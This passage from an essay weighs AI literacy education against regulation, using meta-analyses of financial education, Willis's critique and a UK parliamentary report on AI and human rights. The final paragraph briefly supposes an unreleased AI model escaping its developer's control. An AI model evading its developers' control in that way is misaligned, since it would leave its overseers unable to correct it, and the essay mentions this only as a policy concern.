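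Early evidence supported her. *Financial literacy, financial education, and downstream financial behaviors* (Von der Heyde Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2014) combined 201 studies and found that financial education explained only 0.1 percent of the variation in people's financial behavior, an effect of roughly 0.06 standard deviations. Even courses with many hours of teaching had negligible effects after 20 months.

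*Financial Education Affects Financial Knowledge and Downstream Behaviors* (Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues, 2020), a larger review, found more favorable results. Across 76 randomized experiments with more than 160,000 people, the average effect was 0.20 standard deviations on financial knowledge and 0.10 on behavior such as saving and budgeting. In the 13 randomized experiments in the earlier review, the effect on behavior was only 0.018.

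New experiments account for part of the difference. Kaiser and colleagues first used the earlier review's method, which assumes that every course has the same true effect, and estimated an effect of 0.065. They then let the effect vary between courses, which makes more sense when one course is a brochure and another is a semester of classes, and estimated 0.10. They also found four errors in how the earlier review recorded its data.

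An effect of 0.10 is small but worth having. If half of an untrained group saves at least a certain amount, about 54 percent of a trained group would. The effect was 0.10 in the first six months and 0.06 in the seven experiments that measured it after two years or more, but this difference could be due to chance. Willis's claim that education does almost nothing is therefore too strong.

Her argument against using education as a substitute for regulation holds up better. The experiments compared people who had taken a course with people who had not, under the same laws, so they show that education helps but not that it can replace regulation. Kaiser and colleagues also found the most robust effects on saving and budgeting, which depend largely on people's own habits. Results were less certain for borrowing, where a lender may be trying to mislead the customer.

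Rules can change behavior much more than courses do. Chater and Loewenstein report that Australia once had lower retirement savings than the United States but became a leader after it made substantial contributions compulsory and banned most early withdrawals. This is a comparison of two countries, not an experiment, but even a course twice as good as the average would be unlikely to have such an effect. Willis cites a trial in Indonesia in which farmers who received money in a bank account ended up no better off if they also received training.

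Education does not always displace regulation, however. After the mortgage crisis of 2008, the US Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to enforce the law against predatory lenders. It made consumer education one of the agency's six divisions, The American Prospect reports, and the Senate later held a hearing on financial literacy as a way to prevent the next crisis. The hearing's premise was odd because, as Willis points out, the professionals who sold and traded the risky products understood them, and their firms failed anyway.

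Sometimes the shift in responsibility comes first and education follows. Willis writes that financial education in New Zealand grew out of a decision to cut public pensions. In the United States, employers replaced pensions that guaranteed an income with accounts that workers had to manage, and financial firms then supported research on helping workers save more. The courses did not cause these changes, but they may have made them easier to accept.

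### What the defenders say

*Financial Literacy Education Under Attack* (2008), a post on the credit and bankruptcy blog Credit Slips, responds to Willis. It agrees that regulation would do more good than education if society could have only one, but sees no need to choose. Creditors might fund education hoping it would be a "placebo or proxy for law reform," but it need not become one as long as they don't control the content. The post also argues that education lasts longer, because consumer protection laws "come and go like the wind." Several AI laws were weakened before they took effect, which supports that point, although people also forget what they learn.

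People also need help before new laws take effect. A fraudster who clones a relative's voice is already breaking the law, and a stricter rule for AI developers would not help someone who gets that call today. Von der Heyde Fernandes and colleagues favor "just-in-time" education, which teaches people shortly before a specific decision. Orchinik and Rand's warning about persuasive chatbots worked this way. A bank could similarly warn a customer who is about to send an unusual payment.

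The most ambitious defense is that literacy can build support for rules. Willis herself accepts this argument for the right kind of teaching. She wants schools to produce "finance-informed citizens" who understand that laws shape the market and who can change those laws. In one exercise she suggests, students simulate buying a car on credit. They may not master the algebra, but they learn that sellers sometimes charge vulnerable buyers more, and that the law limits this in some ways and allows it in others. In another, they try to plan for retirement, discover how hard it is, and study how other societies have supported old people.

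An AI lesson could work the same way. Students could spend an hour trying to check a developer's published safety claims about its latest model. They would probably fail, and the teacher could then ask who has the information they needed and what law would make the company release it. The carbon tax experiments give some reason to expect this to work, since support for the tax rose when people learned how little the individual remedy could do.

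Evidence from classrooms is thinner. Willis describes Thomas Lucey's study of trainee social studies teachers, who all began by seeing their job as preparing students to participate as citizens. Some took a conventional course on teaching personal finance, and a number of them then wanted to produce "responsible" citizens who pay their bills and invest well. Others took a course that connected finance to social justice, and some of them came to think that students should also learn to seek justice. Even a small change in how teachers approach a subject may therefore affect whether students learn to adapt to a system or question it.

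People can be critical of AI without asking institutions to change. Ross and colleagues held workshops with 22 young people at three British schools, where participants used AI tools, made collages and designed protest placards about an imagined future. They had informed and critical views on AI, but generally did not use them to criticize their schools or imagine different ones. Most wanted to protect education as it was. Programs such as AI Civics may need to explicitly teach people how to turn their opinions into requests to the institutions that can act on them.

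Tests will influence whether schools teach this. Willis notes that PISA's financial literacy questions focus on managing one's own money. If the media and AI literacy questions in PISA 2029 cover only the careful use of AI tools, many schools will probably teach only that.

### Who can prevent the harm

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concludes that the duty to prevent harm "should sit with those who are best able to do so." The committee was concerned that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, the organizations that use their systems. Deployers often have less money and power, and are not best placed to spot risks. The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

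The committee's reasoning, though not about literacy programs, applies even more strongly to individual users, who usually know less than a deployer. A lawyer can check whether a cited case exists, so teaching lawyers to do so is sensible, though the developer should still reduce the number of invented cases. A job applicant, however, cannot tell whether a hiring system is biased, because that requires comparing its decisions on many applicants. The employer can make that comparison, and the developer can test the system before selling it. Teaching applicants to "use AI responsibly" would therefore be pointless, though teaching them how to complain is useful.

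On this evidence, critics are right that current programs mostly ask individuals to manage risks that others created, and that education is a poor substitute for rules. They have good evidence that other industries have used appeals to individual responsibility to resist regulation, but only circumstantial evidence that AI companies use literacy programs this way. Critics also claim that these programs weaken public support for rules. This is plausible under some conditions, especially when a rule looks costly and people overestimate what individuals can do themselves, but it is far from established as a general effect.

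Responsibility for the most capable models cannot plausibly shift to the public, because no course enables a citizen to stop an unreleased model from escaping its developer's control. The more realistic risk is that governments will count literacy courses as action on AI. Chater and Loewenstein quote the economist Jason Furman's warning that every policy uses some of policymakers' limited time and attention. Canada's 13 million dollars for AI literacy is a small sum for a national government, but launching courses could still take up time that a minister would otherwise use to write a law.
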